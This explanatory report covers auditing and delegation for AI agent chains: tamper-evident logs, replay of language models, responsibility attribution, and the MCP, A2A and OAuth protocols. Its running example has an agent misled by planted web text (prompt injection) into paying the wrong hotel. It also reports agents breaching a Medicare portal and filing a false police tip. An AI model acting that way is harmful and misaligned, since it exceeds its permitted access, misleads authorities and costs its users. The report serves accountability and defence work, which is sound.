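Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that produces evidence of faults automatically, for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Every computer, or node, must run a known program. If B were a conventional booking program, PeerReview would work like this:

1. B logs every message it sends or receives. Each entry has a hash that also depends on the previous one:

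```
h[k] = H(h[k-1] || s[k] || t[k] || H(c[k]))
```

Here H is the hash function, s is the entry's sequence number, t is its type, c is its content, and || is concatenation. Changing an old entry would change every later hash.

2. With each message, B sends a signed copy of its latest hash. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Each can now prove what the other has logged.

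3. Several other nodes act as B's witnesses. They collect the hashes B has signed and ask for the log entries that connect them. If B kept one log for P and a different one for the hotel, it could not produce a single log that matched both sets of hashes.

4. Each witness starts a copy of B's program from a saved state, gives it the inputs in the log and compares its outputs with the ones B logged. Any difference proves that B departed from its program, and other nodes can repeat the check.

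5. If B doesn't respond, the witnesses list it as suspected, because the network may just be slow. B can clear itself by responding.

The signed hashes that other nodes keep are essential. *Traceable World State* (2026) explains that, for robots' logs, an attacker who can replace a whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can calculate a new chain that looks consistent.

PeerReview never provides proof against a node that followed its program. If a fault affects a correct node, the correct nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty nodes involved. This holds only if each faulty node has at least one correct witness. In a network of 1,000 nodes, of which up to a tenth may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain of this. Accepting a small risk makes the system much cheaper. If N is the number of nodes, f the largest fraction that may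 be faulty, and r the acceptable chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, then

```
witnesses per node = ln(1 - (1 - r)^(1/N)) / ln(f)
```

With r at one in a million, nine witnesses are enough.

PeerReview cannot detect some kinds of misbehaviour. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, replaying its program will not reveal the error. PeerReview also cannot detect conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them. For example, if a shared storage system lets users declare how much space they will contribute, and allows zero, the witnesses will not flag a user who declares zero and contributes nothing.

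### Replaying a language model

PeerReview relies on deterministic programs, which always produce the same outputs from the same state and inputs. An agent whose model chooses words partly at random breaks this assumption. Even if B is honest, a witness's copy of B might choose a different hotel than B did. That difference would not prove that B misbehaved, so PeerReview could no longer guarantee that it never accuses an honest node.

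Designers could avoid this problem by leaving the model out of the replay. PeerReview already lets them exclude parts of a node that don't need checking. B's host could log each of the model's replies as an outside input, like a reading from the weather station. A witness could then prove that the host skipped a required check or made a payment the model had not requested. But the witness would have to trust the operator's record of what the model wrote, and could not judge the model's choice of hotel.

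The alternative is to make the model reproducible. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe what this takes: fixed model weights, deterministic software for running the model, recorded random seeds and fixed versions of the tools. (A seed is the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices.) They also run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. The reason is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. In standard computer arithmetic:

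```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A busy server processes several requests together, which can change the order of the arithmetic. The effect is tiny, but it can decide which of two almost equally likely words the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Du and Chen report that this can prevent an exact replay even on software designed to give the same results however it groups requests.

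A recorded seed is good evidence only if the operator could not choose it. If B would pay a certain hotel in 1% of runs, a dishonest operator could find a seed that produces the payment after about 100 tries on average. The replay would then match the log. The operator should have to commit to a seed before it knows the request, or let someone else supply part of the seed.

Companies that provide models over the internet may not allow exact replays. When they don't, Du and Chen repeat the replay many times and report statistical results, including how closely the agents' actions match the recorded ones.

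If the auditor has a copy of the model that B's operator claims to use, another check is possible. The auditor runs the recorded text through the model and calculates how likely the model was to write each word. Suppose the typical probability is 0.5 per word for the stated model and 0.4 for a cheaper one that the operator might have substituted. For a 100-word reply, the stated model is more likely to have produced the text by a factor of

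```
(0.5 / 0.4)^100 = about 5 billion
```

For a one-word reply, the factor is only 1.25. The check therefore works worst on replies such as "approve", which may be the output Alice most needs to check.

Even a perfect check shows only which model produced an output, not whether the output followed Alice's instructions. PeerReview can treat a difference between B's logged output and the replay as a fault because B's program also specifies what B should do. If that program contains a language model, the replay compares the model with itself. Given the same misleading page and the same seed, the witness's copy will pay the same wrong hotel, and PeerReview will find no fault.

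Reproducible software removes variation between runs, but it doesn't supply the missing specification. The witnesses would need a separate rule, such as "the hotel must be within a mile of the station". They could check the recorded payment against that rule without replaying the model.

### Causes and duties

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines signed records with an analysis of what caused the harm. Each message identifies the earlier messages that its author acted on and the effect the author intended. When something goes wrong, Audita sets aside commands whose effects never contributed to the outcome. It then works out what would have happened without the others, and confirms the result by replay. It gives each cause a degree of responsibility:

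```
1 / (|X| + |W|)
```

X is a minimal set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and W is a set of other messages that the test holds fixed. If removing one message would have been enough, its author scores 1. If two agents each gave an order that was sufficient to cause the harm, removing only one order would not have prevented it, so X must contain both and each agent scores ½. The scores are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

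Alice's grant to P, P's grant to B and B's request were all necessary for the $900 payment, so Alice, P and B would all score 1. Causation alone can't distinguish between them. Audita therefore reports separately on the four legal elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. It finds a party culpable only if that party broke a duty and the breach made a difference.

This protects agents that others have set up to take the blame. H's operator could program H to overcharge only when it receives a message from B. B's message would then be a cause of the overcharging, but Audita would not find B culpable, because B broke no duty.

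The duties have to be recorded in a form that a program can test. If B's only duties were to stay within $1,200 and finish by 17:00, B broke none of them, and Audita would report a harm with several causes and no culprit. To get a different result, somebody would have had to turn Alice's wish to stay near the station into a maximum distance beforehand, which would also have allowed the service to refuse the payment.

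In tests on groups of language models solving maths problems, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those made by the standard method, which uses another model as judge. On a benchmark based on reports of robot accidents, Audita identified the planted causes exactly and assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the model judges always blamed someone. Du and Chen cite an earlier benchmark on which the best such judges identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

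Audita's guarantees assume exact replay, secure keys and a record of every way the parties influence each other. If B's host did not record the web page, Audita could not trace the payment back to that page.

### Fault outside the credentials

When every agent stayed within its credentials, an investigator has to look at the people and companies around them:

| Party | Possible fault | Useful evidence |
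|---|---|---|
| Author of the web page | planted the misleading text | who controlled the page |
| B's operator | let B act on strangers' text without a further check | B's configuration and test results |
| Developer of B's model | understated how easily text could mislead it | the developer's tests and warnings |
| P's operator | let P hire B without passing on the condition about location | P's grant and its message to B |
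| Alice | made a vague request or ignored a warning | her request and what P showed her |
| Payment service | ignored its own rules or an obvious warning sign | its log of proofs |

The page's author is the only one who intended the harm, but may be impossible to find. Among the others, the case against B's operator seems strongest. B's operator could foresee prompt injection, which is a well-known danger, and chose which tools B could use and what checks to run before a payment. This ranking could change if B's operator had asked for the condition about location and P's operator had left it out. Alice could have been more precise, but she had no say in how B handled web pages.

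*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes tying each agent's credential cryptographically to the identity of the person who delegated to it, so that other parties can trace its actions to a human. This would help the payment service find Alice, but she may be the person least able to prevent the error. As the root of the chain, she is the source of its authority, but that does not prove she was at fault.

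The proposal's credentials can also describe an agent's limitations, which may help more in assigning fault. In one example, a doctor uses an agent that can read text but not watch video, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credential had stated the limitation, the clinic's software could have asked for a human review. A clinic that ignored such a warning would have a weaker defence than one that received none.

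Assigning responsibility along with authority, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, makes sense between companies. P's operator could accept responsibility to Alice for the whole trip and pass responsibility for bookings to B's operator by contract. But if P assigns responsibility to B, and no person or company is accountable for B, Alice has nobody to claim from. Each transfer of responsibility should therefore identify a person or company that has agreed to accept it.

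### Who can be deterred?

A penalty deters only someone who cares about it and can change their behaviour. In their survey, Feigenbaum and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, in an emergency, needs another practice's patient records. The practice grants temporary access, logs it and reviews the log later. A doctor who invented the emergency would face serious legal and professional penalties.

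A subagent has no career to lose, so deterrence has to work on the people who deploy the agent, develop its model or use it. Suppose B's operator saves $1 per booking by skipping a safety check, and this causes one extra wrong payment in every 500 bookings. If investigators trace half of those payments to the operator, skipping the check stops being profitable only when the penalty for each is above

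```
$1 / (1/500 x 1/2) = $1,000
```

If they trace only a tenth, the penalty has to exceed $5,000. With better records, a smaller penalty can have the same effect. A very large penalty may not work, because a small operator could go bankrupt before paying it. The payment service could avoid this problem by requiring a deposit before it accepts an operator's agents.

Alice need not wait for anyone to decide who was at fault. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe what happens when Jane pays in a shop with her neighbour Mary's credit card. If the card company approves the purchase, it must pay the shop, even if it then has a dispute with Mary. The shop doesn't need to know who Jane is. A similar rule could require the payment service to refund Alice first and then try to recover the $900 from B's operator. The service would then have a reason to demand deposits, keep good logs and refuse agents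 whose operators it cannot identify.

### Months of delay

Harm can't lead to a penalty or refund until somebody notices and reports it. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

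In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both companies acknowledged that the agents were theirs, so the affected organisations didn't have to work out whom to hold responsible. But they lost months in which they could have investigated. PeerReview might not have been faster, since it guarantees only eventual detection. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because a fault may go undetected if evidence of it emerges only after a node has deleted the relevant entries. An operator should therefore keep a subagent's log long after the subagent has stopped running.

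Alice will probably notice that $900 is missing, but a police department has little reason to investigate a message in its spam folder. The operator therefore has to monitor its own agents and report such incidents by a fixed deadline.

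## Why was this research little used, and what do agent protocols take from it?

Signed grants from Alice down to H would give investigators much of the record they need. SPKI has offered a way to make such grants since 1999, but few companies used it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, released SPKI's specifications as "experimental" documents, and they never became standards. KeyNote did slightly better, because the OpenBSD operating system used it to decide which keys could open encrypted connections. In 2007 Becker, Fournet and Gordon wrote that such systems were little used and blamed poor usability. They gave SecPAL a syntax close to English.

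### What field trials showed

Lujo Bauer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the usability explanation with real users through Grey, a system they built so that people could open office doors with their phones and let others in. The phone assembled a logical proof that its owner was allowed to enter, and the door's computer checked it, without showing users the logic.

A 2008 study compared the access rules people said they wanted for their rooms with the rules they had set up using metal keys and using Grey. The rules set up in Grey were closer to what people wanted. Some owners wanted a record of each entry, or wanted to approve a visitor on the spot, and metal keys allow neither. A 2007 report on the trial was less encouraging. It found that a single failure could put someone off the system, that people ignored features they didn't understand, and that Grey was of little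 use to anyone until enough colleagues had joined. A simpler policy language would not have solved any of these problems.

Grey also had an advantage over SPKI because everyone in the building agreed on what "open this door" meant. SPKI left each application to define its own permissions, so a certificate written for Alice's payment service would mean nothing to an airline. X.509 website certificates avoided this problem because they only had to confirm a site's address, which already meant the same thing everywhere. X.509 also came earlier, in 1988, and web browsers were using it before SPKI was finished.

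Grid computing, which links computers at many research institutes, shows how much that head start mattered. A physicist's computing job might run overnight and fetch data from several sites, so it needs her authority while she is asleep. Her software creates a new pair of keys and uses her key to sign a short-lived X.509 certificate for the new pair, called a proxy certificate. The job can then sign another proxy certificate for the next machine. The IETF standardized the method in 2004, and scientists used it across organisations for years.

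Delegation chains were therefore practical when people needed them and existing software could handle them. A proxy could carry restrictions, but most proxies inherited all the user's rights. This removed the need for a shared vocabulary of permissions, but it also gave up attenuation. Many grids have since moved to tokens based on OAuth, which commercial software supports.

OAuth's history suggests that developers also valued simplicity. Its first version required programs to sign their requests. OAuth 2.0, published in 2012, allowed bearer tokens, which a program only has to copy into each request. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares a bearer token to cash, because a thief can use it as easily as its owner can. The delegation chain was also usually short. When Alice lets an app read her calendar, the company that holds the calendar asks her directly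 and issues the token itself, so it doesn't need proof that she agreed.

Usability therefore only partly explains why this research was little used. Most services had no long delegation chains to check, and those that did would have had no shared vocabulary for describing what a chain permitted. AI agents that delegate to other agents create long chains, but this doesn't provide the shared vocabulary.

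### MCP and A2A

MCP, which connects agents to tools, is now the most important place to look for these ideas in practice. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. The version released on July 28 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

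Authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases it on OAuth, and for a tool on a remote server it works roughly like this:

1. P's host sends a request without a token. The server refuses, says where to find its authorization server and may list the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs.
2. The host opens a web page where Alice approves the access.
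3. The authorization server issues a bearer token for that one MCP server.
4. The host attaches the token to every later request.

The server must reject tokens issued for any other service, and it must not pass P's token on. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that if the server calls another service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. These rules prevent a faulty or malicious travel server from using Alice's token elsewhere, but they also break the chain of delegation. If B books through an agency's MCP server, the hotel receives the agency's token, which need not identify B, P or Alice.

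In MCP, authority can also grow during a task. When a token lacks a scope, the server identifies the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token with both the old and new scopes. Under SPKI or Biscuit, B could only narrow the authority P gave it. MCP's approach is not necessarily unsafe, because the authorization server can refuse, but the client may repeatedly request more authority than Alice allowed at the start.

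MCP has not solved the vocabulary problem either. Scopes are short labels such as "files:read", and each server chooses its own. Under the specification, clients should not assume that the scopes a server demands are a subset of those it advertises. A program that doesn't know a server's conventions cannot check attenuation, because it cannot tell whether one label is narrower than another.

The July version made MCP's use of OAuth safer. For example, clients must now check which authorization server sent a response, which stops a malicious server from posing as an honest one. The new version also discourages a form of automatic registration that, as South points out, lets anyone create a client with no link to an accountable person or company. A client can instead identify itself by a web address that hosts its description. But *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, notes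 that agent identity, delegation, audit and authorization of individual requests remain outside the specification.

A2A carries tasks from one agent to another, so it has a greater need for delegation rules. In October 2025, South judged that A2A outlined how agents should authenticate but did not specify how to restrict what agents further down the chain may do. When Donno and colleagues tested a chain of A2A agents, they had to add their own record of the original authorization.

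### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

South edited the white paper that the OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation for online identity, published on October 7, 2025. The paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when a user's agent calls several tools inside one company, but may fall short when agents cross company boundaries, work for long periods without the user, or serve several people at once. For example, people who share an agent in a team's chat channel may have different permissions, and no widely used protocol handles that.

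One proposal at the IETF treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity and credentials. NHI Mgmt Group's *AIMS and agent identity* describes the proposal as a reference model for issuing those credentials and limiting what an agent can reach. Another proposal, for transaction tokens, would have a token service inside an organisation issue a short-lived signed token when a request arrives. The token would carry information about the request, and each program would pass it to the next. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the aim as helping to ensure that authority narrows as programs delegate it. The design would suit P and its own searchers better than H, because H belongs to another company.

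The IETF also began to consider a standard for tracing delegations. Its San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November 2026 included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and uses ranging from consumers' agents to companies' cloud systems. It set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. Such sessions are initial discussions, according to the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)*, so a standard is probably not coming soon.

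Flanagan, reporting on the meeting, observed that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that the service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy made much the same argument about public keys in 1996.

NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards might need to change. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August NIST post that drew on them. The post describes many of the problems as decades old, such as people sharing their passwords with agents and developers leaving long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. It recommends building on OAuth and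 on SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs short-lived identities, and tying tokens to keys so that a thief can't use a stolen token. In October, Booth (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

### How the protocols compare

The older systems do better than MCP and A2A at showing and narrowing a chain:

| System | Can the verifier see the whole chain? | Can a holder attenuate without asking a server? | Does checking work offline and across organisations? | Can someone revoke a single delegation? |
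|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPKI/SDSI | yes | yes | yes, unless a certificate requires a fresh status check | yes, through a status list or by not renewing it |
| Grid proxy certificates | yes | yes, but most users passed on all their rights | yes, between sites that trust the same certificate issuers | usually only by letting it expire |
| Macaroons | the limits, but not who added them | yes | no, only the issuing service can check | yes, if a caveat requires fresh approval |
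| Biscuit, as used in AIP | yes | yes | yes, with the right public key | yes, if services receive a list of revoked tokens |
| OAuth token exchange | sometimes, but it must ignore earlier actors when deciding | no | only where the service trusts the issuing server | the server can refuse new tokens, but old ones may last until they expire |
| Transaction tokens | the context of the original request | no | offline, but within one organisation | usually only by letting it expire |
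| MCP (July 2026) | no | no | only at the server the token names | a client's access, but not a subagent's unless it has its own token |
| A2A (October 2025) | no standard method | depends on the credentials | depends on the credentials | depends on the credentials |

None of these systems helps if an agent operates a website through a browser as its user would. South points out that such an agent bypasses the checks built for programs, and that a site can hardly tell its actions from the user's. Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, would have the agent's platform sign its web requests. The site could then recognise the platform but would still have no proof of what Alice had allowed.

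### Central servers or tokens that holders can narrow

Designers disagree about whether to extend OAuth or adopt capability tokens such as Biscuit, which a holder can narrow without asking a server. South says the choice depends on how an organisation arranges its agents. With OAuth token exchange, P asks an authorization server for a weaker token each time it starts a subagent, so a company can set policy and withdraw access in one place. MCP moved further towards this central control in June 2026 with a new extension. According to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026), the extension lets a company's login system grant access to every approved server.

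The drawback is that P's thousand searchers would need a thousand tokens from the server, each with some delay, and P couldn't start any of them while the server was down. If H's operator and the payment service are different companies, they may not trust the same server. Karp has warned that people who can't easily delegate part of their authority may hand over all of it. NIST found that people commonly give agents their own credentials, which fits this warning, though convenience may explain it equally well. NIST concludes that the secure option must also be the easy one for consumers.

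With a capability token, B can write H's limits into the token immediately, and the payment service can check them without knowing B. The usual objection is that these tokens are hard to revoke. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for them, because Alice's decision to revoke a token doesn't automatically reach every agent that holds a copy. South suggests the Shared Signals Framework, which lets identity providers warn other services of a revocation in nearly real time, but only connected services receive the warning. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which requires a service to count them.

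Alice could issue short-lived grants instead, but her agents would have to renew them regularly and would lose some of the independence that made capability tokens attractive. Whichever design she chose, quick revocation would require someone to stay online.

The two approaches can also work together. An authorization server could issue P's token, and P could narrow it for its own searchers without going back to the server. Signed grants have a clearer advantage for H, because no single company controls the whole chain. Even so, OAuth will probably remain the starting point, since the services that hold people's money and data already accept its tokens. The verifiable actor chains proposed by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues would add some of SPKI's evidence to OAuth without replacing it.

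### Who writes the policy, and who approves it?

Language models might seem to remove the obstacle that the SecPAL paper identified, because Alice can describe what she wants and let a model write the rules. South recommends this arrangement, in which the user approves an instruction in plain language, a model helps translate it into a policy, and ordinary software enforces the policy.

But if Alice approves only her own sentence, she hasn't checked the translation, and even the best procedure that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested got only about half the policies right. To catch a bad policy, she has to check the rules themselves, which takes the skill that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

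Asking her about each action instead would quickly overwhelm her. South expects that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. If Alice spent ten seconds on each of 2,000 requests, she would need

```
2,000 x 10 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours
```

She would more likely start approving everything. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send someone so many login requests that the person finally accepts one. Owners in the Grey study wanted to approve some visitors individually, but an office door gets far fewer requests than an agent can make.

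Software could allow routine actions and refer only unusual ones to Alice. If it referred 1% of the 2,000, she would spend about three minutes a day on them. South suggests sending these requests to her phone through CIBA, an existing standard, so the agent can continue with other work while it waits. Her safety would depend mostly on how the software chose the 1%, and it might well treat B's $900 hotel payment as routine.

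CIBA lets the agent attach a message to the request explaining what it wants to do. That helps if the agent is reliable, but an agent misled by a web page may describe the wrong hotel as "close to the station". The payment service should write the message itself, using the amount and recipient in the actual request, and take the hotel's address from a source the agent cannot edit.

AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, separates two kinds of approval. As South describes, Alice signs an "intent mandate" when she gives the instruction and a "cart mandate" when she approves a particular purchase. For a task she has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate. This saves Alice an interruption, but if her intent mandate leaves out the distance from the station, the agent can approve the wrong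 hotel without asking her.
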